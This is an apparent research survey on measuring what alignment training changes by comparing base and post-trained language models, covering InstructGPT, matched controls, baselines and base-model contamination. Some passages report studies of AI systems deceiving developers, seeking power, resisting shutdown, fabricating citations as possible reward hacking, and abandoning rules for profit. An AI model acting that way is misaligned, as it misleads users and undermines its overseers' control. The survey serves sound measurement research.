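By varying the mix of answers in the SFT data, they produced eleven checkpoints with scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further. DPO on an evenly balanced mix left the checkpoints close to where they started, so a researcher who subtracted the SFT score would conclude that DPO has no effect on political leaning. But DPO could move even a strongly partisan checkpoint back to the middle when the data contained a clear majority of opposing answers. A second round of SFT on balanced data brought all the checkpoints to roughly equal agreement. Its measured effect would be a rise of about half a point for the most Republican checkpoint, a fall of about half a point for the most Democratic one, and no change for one already in the middle. The effect of a training stage in one lineage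 therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

### InstructGPT and the prompted base

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using RLHF, compared with both raw and prompted GPT-3. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, human labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of raw GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). The figure fell to 71% (±4) when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, a prefix of examples that two of the authors had competed to find.

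A fall from 85% to 71% sounds modest, but percentages are a poor scale for this because they bunch up near 100. Odds are clearer:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Without the prompt, the odds in InstructGPT's favour were about 5.7 to 1 (0.85/0.15). The few examples in the prompt cut them by more than half, to about 2.4 to 1 (0.71/0.29). The margins of error give ranges of 4.6 to 7.3 and 2.0 to 3.0, which don't overlap.

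With one more assumption, these numbers also give a rough estimate of how much the prompt was worth. InstructGPT's reward model treats the logarithm of the odds as a difference in quality between two responses. If whole models can be placed on such a scale, the odds multiply:

odds(InstructGPT over raw) = odds(InstructGPT over prompted) × odds(prompted over raw)

The last term is about 2.3, so labellers would have preferred prompted GPT-3 to raw GPT-3 about 70% of the time. On the logarithmic scale, the prompt covers nearly half the distance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. Real preferences may not fit the assumption, but the prompt clearly achieved a large part of the improvement that came from all the demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning.

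Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks with instructions, and with GPT-3 fine-tuned on a similar collection called T0. Labellers rated both fine-tuned models about level with prompted GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. This suggests that not just any instruction tuning would have produced InstructGPT's advantage. The control is rough, because the FLAN and T0 models differed from InstructGPT in the amount of training data and had no RLHF. However, InstructGPT's SFT checkpoint, which also had no RLHF, did slightly better than both.

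The test questions can also favour one model. Most of InstructGPT's test prompts came from customers who had been using early versions of InstructGPT, so they were written as instructions. GPT-3's customers had learned to write prompts for a model that continues text. Ouyang and colleagues thought their main test probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3. They left out the few-shot prefix in that test because these prompts already suited GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. InstructGPT therefore did better than GPT-3 on both sets of prompts, which is much stronger evidence than a win on its own prompts alone. Most comparisons of base and aligned models use only questions written for assistants.

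### When the base model is the wrong comparison

A base model's wrong answer may be an accurate imitation of its training text rather than a failed attempt at the right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper about testing base models for reasoning, that this text includes mistakes. For example, a good textbook may print a wrong answer after a question and then explain the error. They found passages of this kind in a public pretraining corpus. A program that scores the letter will mark a base model wrong for continuing a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because", even though the model is imitating such a textbook fairly well.

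Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's correct answers can also be accidental. Interpretability researchers have found a mechanism that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by discarding the repeated name and writing the other one. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, which is valid, although the rule involves no logic. They conclude that researchers should not treat a base model's output as a genuine attempt at an answer, or assume that findings about base models hold for instruct models.

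This warning seems too strict about correct answers. The Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems on its first attempt, which no rule about repeated words could do. The warning is much more convincing for wrong answers, because a low score from a raw base model is compatible with almost any level of ability. A large gain over that score can therefore measure changed behaviour accurately and still be useless as a measure of new ability. Worked examples in the prompt probably remove much of the problem, since they make a correct answer the most natural continuation.

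A raw base model can look too good when the test measures harm. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open-weight models at different stages of training and checked whether the works they cited existed. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. But a base model that ignores a request for sources has few opportunities to invent one, so the rise doesn't by itself show that post-training teaches models to make things up. Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results.

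The study's strongest result uses a second baseline, the same model without a request for citations. If F is the rate of fabrication, the quantity of interest is

[F(post-trained, asked) − F(post-trained, not asked)] − [F(base, asked) − F(base, not asked)]

which cancels any fixed difference between the two kinds of model. Across twelve checkpoints it came to 47.8 points. Naboulsi also tried a prompt that called for an equally long answer but no sources, in case length was the real cause. The request for citations had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and by 12.6 in the version registered in advance. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure and its size is not. The base models did not all react alike, either. Three fabricated less when asked for sources, and a fourth, added later, fabricated more.

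Outsiders cannot compare the leading commercial assistants with their base models, because the developers keep the base models and SFT checkpoints private. The developers also rarely disclose enough about the training for anyone to build a matched control. Outsiders can compare one release with the next, or one prompt with another on the same model, as Naboulsi did. Comparing prompts shows what the model does now and how easily a prompt shifts it, but neither method can show how much of the behaviour came from alignment training.

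### Matched controls

To get a matched control, a researcher usually has to train at least one of the two models.

Tice and colleagues did this at the level of pretraining. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, at about $35,000 each, on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. The models differed only in their training data about AI. The first had ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The third and fourth had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and behaving well for the fourth. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO.

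The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the researchers' two-option test. They tested each post-trained model without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and with each of three system prompts, which called it an AI assistant, a helpful one, or a helpful, honest and harmless one.

| Data about AI | Base model | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
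|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 35 | 41 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 31 | 31 | 33 | 28 |
| Bad AI added | 51 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 21 |
| Good AI added | 9 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 9 |

The model with ordinary data is the control. Among the base models, adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, filtering lowered it by 14, and adding bad examples raised it by 6. Some of this could be because the synthetic documents described scenarios like those in the test. On 1,503 further questions for which nobody had written documents, the rate was 40% for the control, 22% with filtering, 40% with bad examples and 6% with good examples. The good examples therefore kept almost all of their benefit on these questions, but the bad examples no longer raised the rate.

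Post-training narrowed the gap between the control and the model trained on good examples from 36 points to between 22 and 29, depending on the system prompt. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was 6 points worse than the control before post-training, but 8 to 16 points better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad documents only during midtraining, the model stayed worse than the control under every system prompt. Comparing only the base models would therefore correctly predict that the bad documents hurt the post-trained model in the midtraining-only case, but would get the direction of the effect wrong in the other.

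The table also shows that a single gain over a base model reveals little about a training recipe. The base models' test prompts described them as an artificial intelligence, so the fairest comparison is with the "AI assistant" column. In that comparison, identical post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 24 points in the model with bad examples and by 4 points in the control. The rate hardly changed in the filtered model and rose by 3 points in the model with good examples.

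Tice and colleagues suggest that alignment training made the best model slightly worse because of a mismatch in the data. The good examples dealt with loss of control, such as an AI that could deceive its developers or seek power and chooses not to. The safety data in post-training was mostly about misuse, such as users who ask for toxic text or dangerous information. Learning to refuse a malicious user does not teach a model to accept being shut down, and the extra training could have weakened what the model had learned before. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by post-training on better-matched data. The rise of 3 points could also be chance, because each model comes from a single training run and the published margins of error cover only differences between prompts. Under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, there was no rise.

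Later training may also undo an ingredient's effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model to follow a set of rules even at the expense of profit, and trained a control on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. The first model followed the rules in 90% of test cases, but in only 13% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the rules.

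### Relative gains favour weak starting points

Relative gain is the improvement in points divided by the baseline score, so the same improvement looks larger when the starting model is worse. The highest possible relative gain on a 100-point test is (100 − baseline)/baseline, which is 150% for a model that starts at 40 and 35% for one that starts at 74.

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) applied the same preference training to five code-writing models, starting once from the pretrained version of each and once from the instruction-tuned version. On tests of whether the code works, the pretrained versions improved by 28.8% on average and the instruction-tuned versions by 4.9%.

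Such percentages can hide which model performs better, as the results for Llama 3 8B show. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, DPO raised the pretrained version's score from 0.372 to 0.530 (from 61 problems to 87), a gain of 42%. It lowered the instruct version's score from 0.610 to 0.561 (from 100 problems to 92), a loss of 8%. The pretrained version still scored lower than the instruct version after DPO. Sivapiran and Uddin note that aligned pretrained models generally remained inferior, and they publish the raw scores so readers don't have to rely on the percentages.

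Percentage changes are more misleading when the baseline score is near zero. When another language model rated code quality out of 10, the pretrained CodeLlama 7B improved from 0.48 to 0.84, or 75%. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 5.42 to 6.53, or 20%, although its gain in points was three times as large. The paper also describes a 40% fall for CodeLlama as a catastrophic failure. This appears to be the drop from 0.030 to 0.018 on HumanEval, or from five solved problems to three.

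Sivapiran and Uddin surveyed 30 practitioners about which kind of gain matters in practice. Half prioritized relative improvement and 40% prioritized absolute performance. When asked to choose between a model that had improved by 40% to reach a score of 80% and one that had improved by 5% to reach 85%, 46.7% chose the first. But they also told respondents that the first model had improved in security, compliance and readability, while the second had standard code quality, so those who chose the first may have wanted secure code and not cared about the percentage.

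Relative change makes sense for rates of harm, since a fall from 2% to 1% means half as many harmful answers. The share of errors removed has the opposite bias to relative gain. It makes gains by strong models look larger, because going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of all errors. It is safest to report both models' scores so that readers can calculate the change themselves.

A starting model can also look weak because someone tested it badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. Most of them reported a score for the starting model well below the one from its developer or from standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested properly. A better prompt or better sampling settings might have produced some of the claimed gains without any training.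 The same problem occurs outside language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. Sixty of those papers underreported how well the numerical methods perform.

### A change of baseline can reverse a ranking

A stricter baseline often changes how models rank by gain, so the choice of baseline matters more than it would if every model's gain shrank by the same amount. The best evidence comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. The gain from this prompting is the model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly.

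In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) obtained the direct answer in two ways. For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The models were all assistants, not base models, but choosing between these baselines resembles choosing between a raw and a prompted base model, since the weights are the same and only the way of asking differs.

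Many models reasoned even when told to give only the answer. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models, ran with its reasoning mode off and still wrote more than 16 tokens for 79% of the questions from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Its gain from chain-of-thought prompting was only 2.7 points over its requested answers, because most of those were already long and often contained reasoning steps. The gain over its forced answers was 16.0 points.

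Ariel and colleagues relate the two gains by a simple approximation, where w is the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens:

gain over requested ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced

For Qwen4-Max, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The choice of baseline can also change which model gains more. Suppose one model gains 16 points over its forced answers and has a w of 0.8, while another gains 10 and has a w of 0.1. Over requested answers, the formula gives a gain of about 3 points for the first and 9 for the second.

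Such reversals were common among the 29 smaller open-weight models the study focused on. Changing the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in 20% of pairs on school mathematics, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on a set of logic and language tasks. Some of these pairs were near-ties, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines still reversed order. The approximation failed on questions about Wikipedia passages, where a long answer is often just a long name.

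The choice of baseline also affected how well the results supported the earlier claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps larger models more. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven of eight model series with the requested baseline but in only four with the forced one. On the logic and language tasks, it held in six series with the requested baseline and in all eight with the forced one, so neither baseline consistently supports the claim.

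Few-shot examples, in this case five solved questions with answers but no working, lowered the models' accuracy on school mathematics by 5.67 points when they could write freely, but raised it by 2.87 points with forced answers. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Few-shot examples are also the usual way to help a base model, and they may change more than the format of its answers.

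Ariel and colleagues say that neither baseline is correct for every purpose. A team that will ask its models for short answers should measure gains over the answers that request produces. In their simulation, such a team had to choose the one-third of its models that would benefit most from chain-of-thought prompting. When it chose by gains over forced answers, it lost 13 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with choosing by gains over requested ones. The forced baseline is better for removing written reasoning, but cutting a model short can disturb its answers in other ways. Reasoning can no longer be switched off in the flagship models of three leading developers, so anyone who wants a direct answer from them has to construct it, and the size of the gain will depend on the method used.

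## Checking how unaligned a released base model is

An aligned model's gain over its base model shows the full effect of alignment training only if the base model has had none. Many recent base models were released before post-training but have still had a little, because their pretraining or midtraining text included instructions with good answers, some written by older assistants. Such a base model already behaves partly like an assistant, so the measured gain can understate the full effect.

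### How assistant behaviour gets in

Instruction data is the most direct way for assistant behavior to get into a base model. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that pretraining for Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to improve instruction-following, but it doesn't give the amount. Ettinger and colleagues give the amounts for Olmo 3. Its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens includes 5.0 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from the Tülu 3 SFT data, a collection made for fine-tuning assistants. At least another 4.6 billion are reasoning traces, in which models such as QwQ and Gemini work through problems in writing. Together these sources make up more than a tenth of the mix.

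Assistants also write or rewrite ordinary pretraining text. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of the corpus and to filter out poor documents. If an assistant writes pretraining text, the base model may pick up some of its habits even when the text isn't a conversation.

Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". *Gemma 2* (2024) says the aim was to make harmful output less likely from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models. The filtering method was the same as for the first Gemma, which *Gemma* (2024) describes as a combination of simple rules and trained classifiers. Such filtering adds no assistant dialogues to the corpus, but it removes examples of people answering dangerous questions, which may make refusal a more likely continuation. Google still filters in some form, as the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes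 removing personal information and other sensitive data.

Finally, a developer can train assistant behaviour into a base model by accident. People have posted many chatbot conversations online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone who scrapes the web after that date collects some of them.

### Is it still a base model?

The 2024 study that found refusals in base models started an argument about whether two of its three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, were base models. One side defines a base model by its training objective, so any model trained only to predict the next token counts. On this view, it hardly matters what the text was or whether instructions came early or late in training. The other side defines a base model by its data, as a model of what people wrote on the internet, which excludes models trained on private instruction examples and machine-written text.

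The objective alone can't settle it, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. A definition by objective would let in SFT checkpoints, which both sides would want to keep out. It would also exclude some models that everyone calls base models. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger teacher:

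loss = −Σ P_teacher(x | context) · log P_student(x | context)

where the sum runs over every token x that could come next. The ordinary loss looks only at the token that actually followed. Here the student also learns which other tokens the teacher considered likely, so a teacher with an assistant's habits could pass them on through text that contains no assistant. The 9-billion-parameter version is the one in the refusal study. *Gemma 2* indicates that its teacher had 27 billion parameters, but the account of the distillation doesn't say whether that teacher had been through post-training.

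Defining a base model by its training data gives no obvious cut-off, since people wrote advice columns and lists of frequently asked questions long before chatbots existed. *It's All Training* (2026) shows that models can learn to follow instructions without any supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities trained such models on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers that they made from 58,698 Wikipedia articles using language models. In the part of SYNTH that teaches facts, 20% of the examples are meant to elicit a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

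A SYNTH model is a base model by its training objective, but it would be useless as a baseline for alignment research because the assistant behaviour is present at every point in its training. For comparison, the researchers had to train two more models with the same architecture and 600 million parameters, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Neither produced valid answers to multiple-choice questions until after post-training.

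When choosing a baseline, it is more useful to ask whether the model's training data overlaps with the behaviour under study than whether it counts as a true base model. The reasoning traces in Olmo 3's training data are a serious problem for measuring what post-training does to mathematics, but probably a minor one for measuring refusals. Gemma 2's safety filtering is a serious problem for measuring refusals and probably a minor one for mathematics.

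### Refusals older than ChatGPT

Chatbot text can't be the only source of refusals in base models, because models trained before ChatGPT's release also refuse. Meta's LLaMA 1, one such model, refuses about half of harmful requests. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a corpus that dates from 2020. When one of the refusal study's researchers tested Pythia 12B with a prompt that only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of the harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them.

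A base model can therefore refuse requests without having been trained on chatbot transcripts. Ordinary people are a likely source of refusals, since they often write online that they can't help because they don't know how. Many of Pythia's refusals were similar statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help, and much of its other output was nonsense.

The older models don't show where a newer model's refusals come from, though. LLaMA 1 refused about as often as the newer base models, but more bluntly, while many refusals from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 read like a chatbot's. Contamination may therefore affect the wording of refusals more than their frequency, although three models are too few to be confident. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% also shows why old and new models should be compared using the same prompt.

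### A prediction that failed

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied when models learn to talk about themselves as chatbots do. Šekrst tested 34 checkpoints of an older model, Pythia 410M, which was trained on the Pile. For a newer model, OLMo 2 1B, whose corpus includes chatbot transcripts, Šekrst tested 32 base checkpoints and then the SFT, DPO and finished instruct versions.

In one test, Šekrst used the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", which a chatbot might well continue with "feelings", and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. Šekrst predicted that the newer base model would have learned the chatbot's stock phrasing from its training data. The table gives the shares of two of the six words.

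| Checkpoint | "feelings" | "access" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, end of pretraining | 0.5% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 1B, end of pretraining | 0.1% | 96% |
| OLMo 2 1B, during midtraining | 0.1–0.2% | 95–98% |
| OLMo 2 1B, after SFT | 25% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 1B, finished instruct model | 21% | 25% |

The prediction failed, because "feelings" was no more likely after pretraining on four trillion tokens of newer text than it was in Pythia. SFT on about 0.65 billion tokens then raised its probability almost 200-fold. Phrase frequencies in the training data may explain this. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, which Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's corpus, and 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data. Before SFT the model was completing an everyday English phrase, and in Dolma people write "I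 don't have access" about 34 times as often as "I don't have feelings".

The newer corpus did have an effect elsewhere. When Šekrst sampled free continuations of questions about inner life, the OLMo 2 base checkpoints spoke as an AI in 765 of 40,000. About three quarters of these came from a prompt that asked for the next line of a story about a chatbot. Pythia 410M spoke as an AI in 62 of 42,500, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. So the newer base model can speak as a chatbot when it is continuing a story about one, but rarely does so otherwise.

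This is reassuring for anyone who uses OLMo 2 as a baseline for how models describe themselves, but it may not hold for other behaviour, because assistant data can change a base model heavily in some respects and barely in others. Midtraining quadrupled the same lineage's score for writing how-to procedures in *How2Everything*, but didn't raise the probability of "feelings".

It also may not apply to Olmo 3, whose midtraining mix includes 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data. If that data contains the formula as often as the version Šekrst counted, the mix holds roughly 2,900 copies, or 29 per billion tokens, about a hundred times the rate in Dolma. Running the same test on Olmo 3's public checkpoints would show whether that many copies are enough to change the base model.

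### Releases made as clean baselines

Arcee AI, a model developer, has released a checkpoint specifically for researchers who want a base model without these additions. In its announcement, *Trinity Large*, the company complains that most base releases have "some instruction data baked in". The checkpoint, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, has 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no instruction data and before annealing, the late stage in which developers lower the learning rate and usually switch to more carefully selected data. The same run continued to 17 trillion tokens and produced the full base model, *Trinity-Large-Base*.

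| Test | TrueBase (10 trillion tokens) | Full base (17 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| MATH-500 | 48.2 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | 81.5 | 80.8 |

The full base model is far better at mathematics and only slightly better at recalling facts, which fits a training run whose later phases contained more mathematics and code. Arcee AI lists no instruction data for either checkpoint, so by its account such data does not explain the gap. According to the company, the two checkpoints differ in the amount of training, the mix of data and the annealing.

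A base model trained without instruction data may still have been trained on text written by models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. Most of the synthetic text is web pages that models rephrased, some of them as question–answer pairs. If the synthetic text was spread evenly through the pool, TrueBase was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of it. A question followed by a good answer is very close to an instruction example, so "no instruction data" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

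TrueBase is too big for cheap experiments, since its weights take up about 800 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* is a smaller alternative with 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, saved after 8.8 trillion tokens. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, Trinity Mini was trained in three phases of 7, 1.8 and 1.2 trillion tokens, with better and more specialised data in each successive phase. The first two phases add up to 8.8 trillion tokens, so this checkpoint has apparently already been through one shift towards selected data, whereas TrueBase comes from the first phase of its run. "Pre-anneal" describes only the learning rate, so the data mix may already have changed by that point.

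### A checking procedure

A researcher can start with the data section of the technical report, looking for instruction data, synthetic or rephrased text, safety filtering and distillation. The exact model size matters because models in one family can be trained differently. Qwen's developers trained Qwen2 0.5B on a 12-trillion-token dataset with looser quality standards, and the larger dense models on 7 trillion tokens that met stricter ones. Documentation can be ambiguous, and it won't reveal what the developer left out or didn't know about, such as transcripts in scraped pages. Qwen's page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes the model as "pre-trained only", but the overview on that page gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training".

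The next step is to run the planned test on a checkpoint from before midtraining or annealing as well, if one is available. Olmo 3's are public, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists their names. The end of pretraining is stage1-step1413814 for the 7-billion-parameter model and stage1-step656000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. If the earlier checkpoint behaves the same way as the final base model, midtraining probably isn't the source of the behaviour. This check misses anything in the main pretraining mix, which is where Qwen2's instruction data went. If the two checkpoints behave differently, the cause may simply be that the later one is more capable.

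The third check is to give the base model a request in its family's chat template. Templates mark the turns with special tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain, so a model that has never trained on them should answer poorly. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the refusal study had to change the template to get usable answers. Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with its own template, which suggests that it had seen text in that format.

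Passing the test doesn't show how much chat text a model was trained on. Qwen deliberately trained the turn markers of Qwen3.5-9B-Base to make later fine-tuning more efficient, so a model might handle the template after fairly little chat data. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is free of alignment influences, since Gemma 2 fails it even though its corpus was filtered for safety. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" don't work for this test, because even Pythia can continue a dialogue written that way.

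Researchers can also ask the model who it is and who made it. A base model that names a particular chatbot was almost certainly trained on that chatbot's output. But developers can easily remove this evidence. Gemma 2's developers deleted examples of mistaken self-identification from their synthetic post-training data, and doing the same to pretraining data would hide where the text came from while keeping its other effects.

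The format of the question matters even more. In Šekrst's tests, the finished OLMo 2 assistant spoke of itself as an AI in 34% of answers with its chat template and in only 5% with plain text, against 2% for the base model. A tester who used only plain text could mistake a fully post-trained model for a base model. The question therefore needs asking in both formats, and many times. If a model identifies itself as an AI with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

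(1 − p)^n

which for p = 0.05 is 28% with 25 samples and 0.6% with 100.

The last check is to give the same prompts to an older model. Pythia and LLaMA 1 are the obvious choices because their weights are available. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used OpenAI's davinci-002, which they compared to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of radioactive fallout. They note that nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. If the old model shows the behaviour too, chatbot text isn't needed to explain it. If only the new model does, the cause could be chatbot text or greater ability.

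### What contamination does to the gain

Suppose that a clean base model refuses 10% of harmful requests and its aligned version refuses 90%, so the full effect of assistant data is 80 points. If some of that data was already in pretraining, the base model might refuse 50%, and the measured gain falls to 40. In general,

measured gain = (1 − c) × full effect

where c is the share of the effect that the base model already shows, here one half. The 40 points are still a correct measurement of what post-training added to this particular base model. They are wrong only as an answer to a broader question, how much of the model's behaviour comes from anyone's decision to train an assistant. The 42 points that post-training added in the 2024 refusal study have the same limitation.

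A small gain from instruction tuning is not a reliable sign that the base model was contaminated. Instruction tuning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 71.3 to 72.3, even though the base model couldn't follow its own chat template. Post-training can add little to a score on a knowledge test, whatever data the base model was trained on.

Replacing the contaminated base model with an older one doesn't recover the full effect of alignment, because the measured gain then also includes every other improvement between the two base models. Those improvements can be large even within a single training run. *Trinity Large* reports that the chat version, Trinity-Large-Preview, scored 75.2 on MMLU-Pro. If the tests were run the same way, that is 9.2 points above the full base model and 23.6 above TrueBase. The extra 14.4 points come from further base training,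 and crediting them to alignment would more than double its apparent effect. The gap in ability between Pythia and a current model is likely much larger.

For refusals, a researcher can't assume that the old and new base models give a lower and an upper bound. A more capable model recognises more of the dangerous requests, which should raise its refusal rate, but it also gives fewer of the confused non-answers that count as refusals in weak models, which should lower it. A better comparison uses an early checkpoint from the newer lineage that matches the old model's score on an unrelated ability test. If the two still refuse at different rates, the difference is less likely to come from ability and more likely to come from the training text. To confirm that the text is the cause, a researcher would have to train matched models with and without it, as Tice and colleagues did when they filtered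 out discussion of AI.

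## Choosing a small open-weight base model

Building a matched control means training models, which most researchers can afford only if the models are small. Many base models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Five criteria, in rough order of importance, narrow the choice. The behaviour under study has to be measurable in the model, and the base model and later checkpoints of the same lineage have to be public. The developer should document the training data and offer several sizes, and the licence and memory requirements have to suit the lab. Measurability comes first because a lab can't learn much from a model that never shows the behaviour, and memory comes last because a lab can rent a bigger GPU.

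### Can the model show the behaviour?

A model can suit one study and not another. OLMo 2 1B scores only 40.0 on MMLU even after post-training, according to the model card *OLMo 2 0425 1B* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Guessing would score 25 on this four-option test, and by the guessing formula used for forgetting, luck accounts for half of the model's correct answers. That makes it a poor choice for studying lost knowledge, but it scores 87.6 on Ai2's safety tests, so it could work well for studying refusals. Some models are too weak for almost any study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which skills emerge, left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed so poorly.

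For tasks with checkable answers, a researcher can measure pass@k before choosing. This is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of 77%.

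Reinforcement learning needs at least a few successes. The usual methods compare each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and reinforce the attempts that did better than average. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, point out.

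When a task has no right answer, the researcher should at least check how many responses the scoring program can parse. In Baines and colleagues' experiments on rules and profit, before fine-tuning on the task, the control version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave unparseable answers 94 to 95% of the time, compared with 42 to 59% for Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could learn very little about the 4B model from any rate computed on its few parseable answers.

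### Finding the true parent

A base model and an assistant with similar names may not belong to the same lineage. The InternLM2 family has two public 7-billion-parameter models that look like the base, one of which has had additional pretraining. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation, used the one without it because the SFT model's card lists that model as the starting point. Subtracting the other model's score from the SFT model's score would have mixed the effect of SFT with that of the additional pretraining.

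Qwen publishes only the base and final versions of Qwen3 8B. To study the stages in between, *Coopshift* used Nemotron-Cascade, which Nvidia trained from the same base model and released with SFT and RLHF checkpoints. Its checkpoints are a reasonable substitute for studying what SFT does to a Qwen base model, but they can't explain the behaviour of Qwen's own assistant.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists full lineages for OLMo 2 at four sizes and for Olmo 3 7B, all available without special permission. It also records the exact version of each download, in case a developer later replaces the files. Another option is Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus was trained with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, whereas OLMo's developers put DPO before reinforcement learning. A behaviour that appears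 after DPO in both lineages is less likely to be caused by DPO's place in the sequence.

Checkpoint labels also need some care. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists a "mid training" checkpoint under post-training. The training report, *SmolLM3*, describes this stage as adapting the model to long texts and reasoning after the main pretraining. If a researcher used that checkpoint as the base, the measured gain would exclude the effect of the reasoning training.

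Researchers can use pretraining checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Hugging Face saved a SmolLM3 checkpoint every 94.4 billion tokens. Pythia offers even more detail, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 of its checkpoints, including 11 from the first 512 training steps. Pythia is good for historical comparison, but it doesn't provide a ready-made pair of base and aligned models because EleutherAI released no assistant version.

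### Data, sizes and licences

Public training data matters because all the leading open candidates were trained on some assistant data. The midtraining mixes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both contain instruction data, and Hugging Face added instruction and reasoning datasets to SmolLM3's mathematics data near the end of pretraining. A researcher can at least search this data for examples of the behaviour under study.

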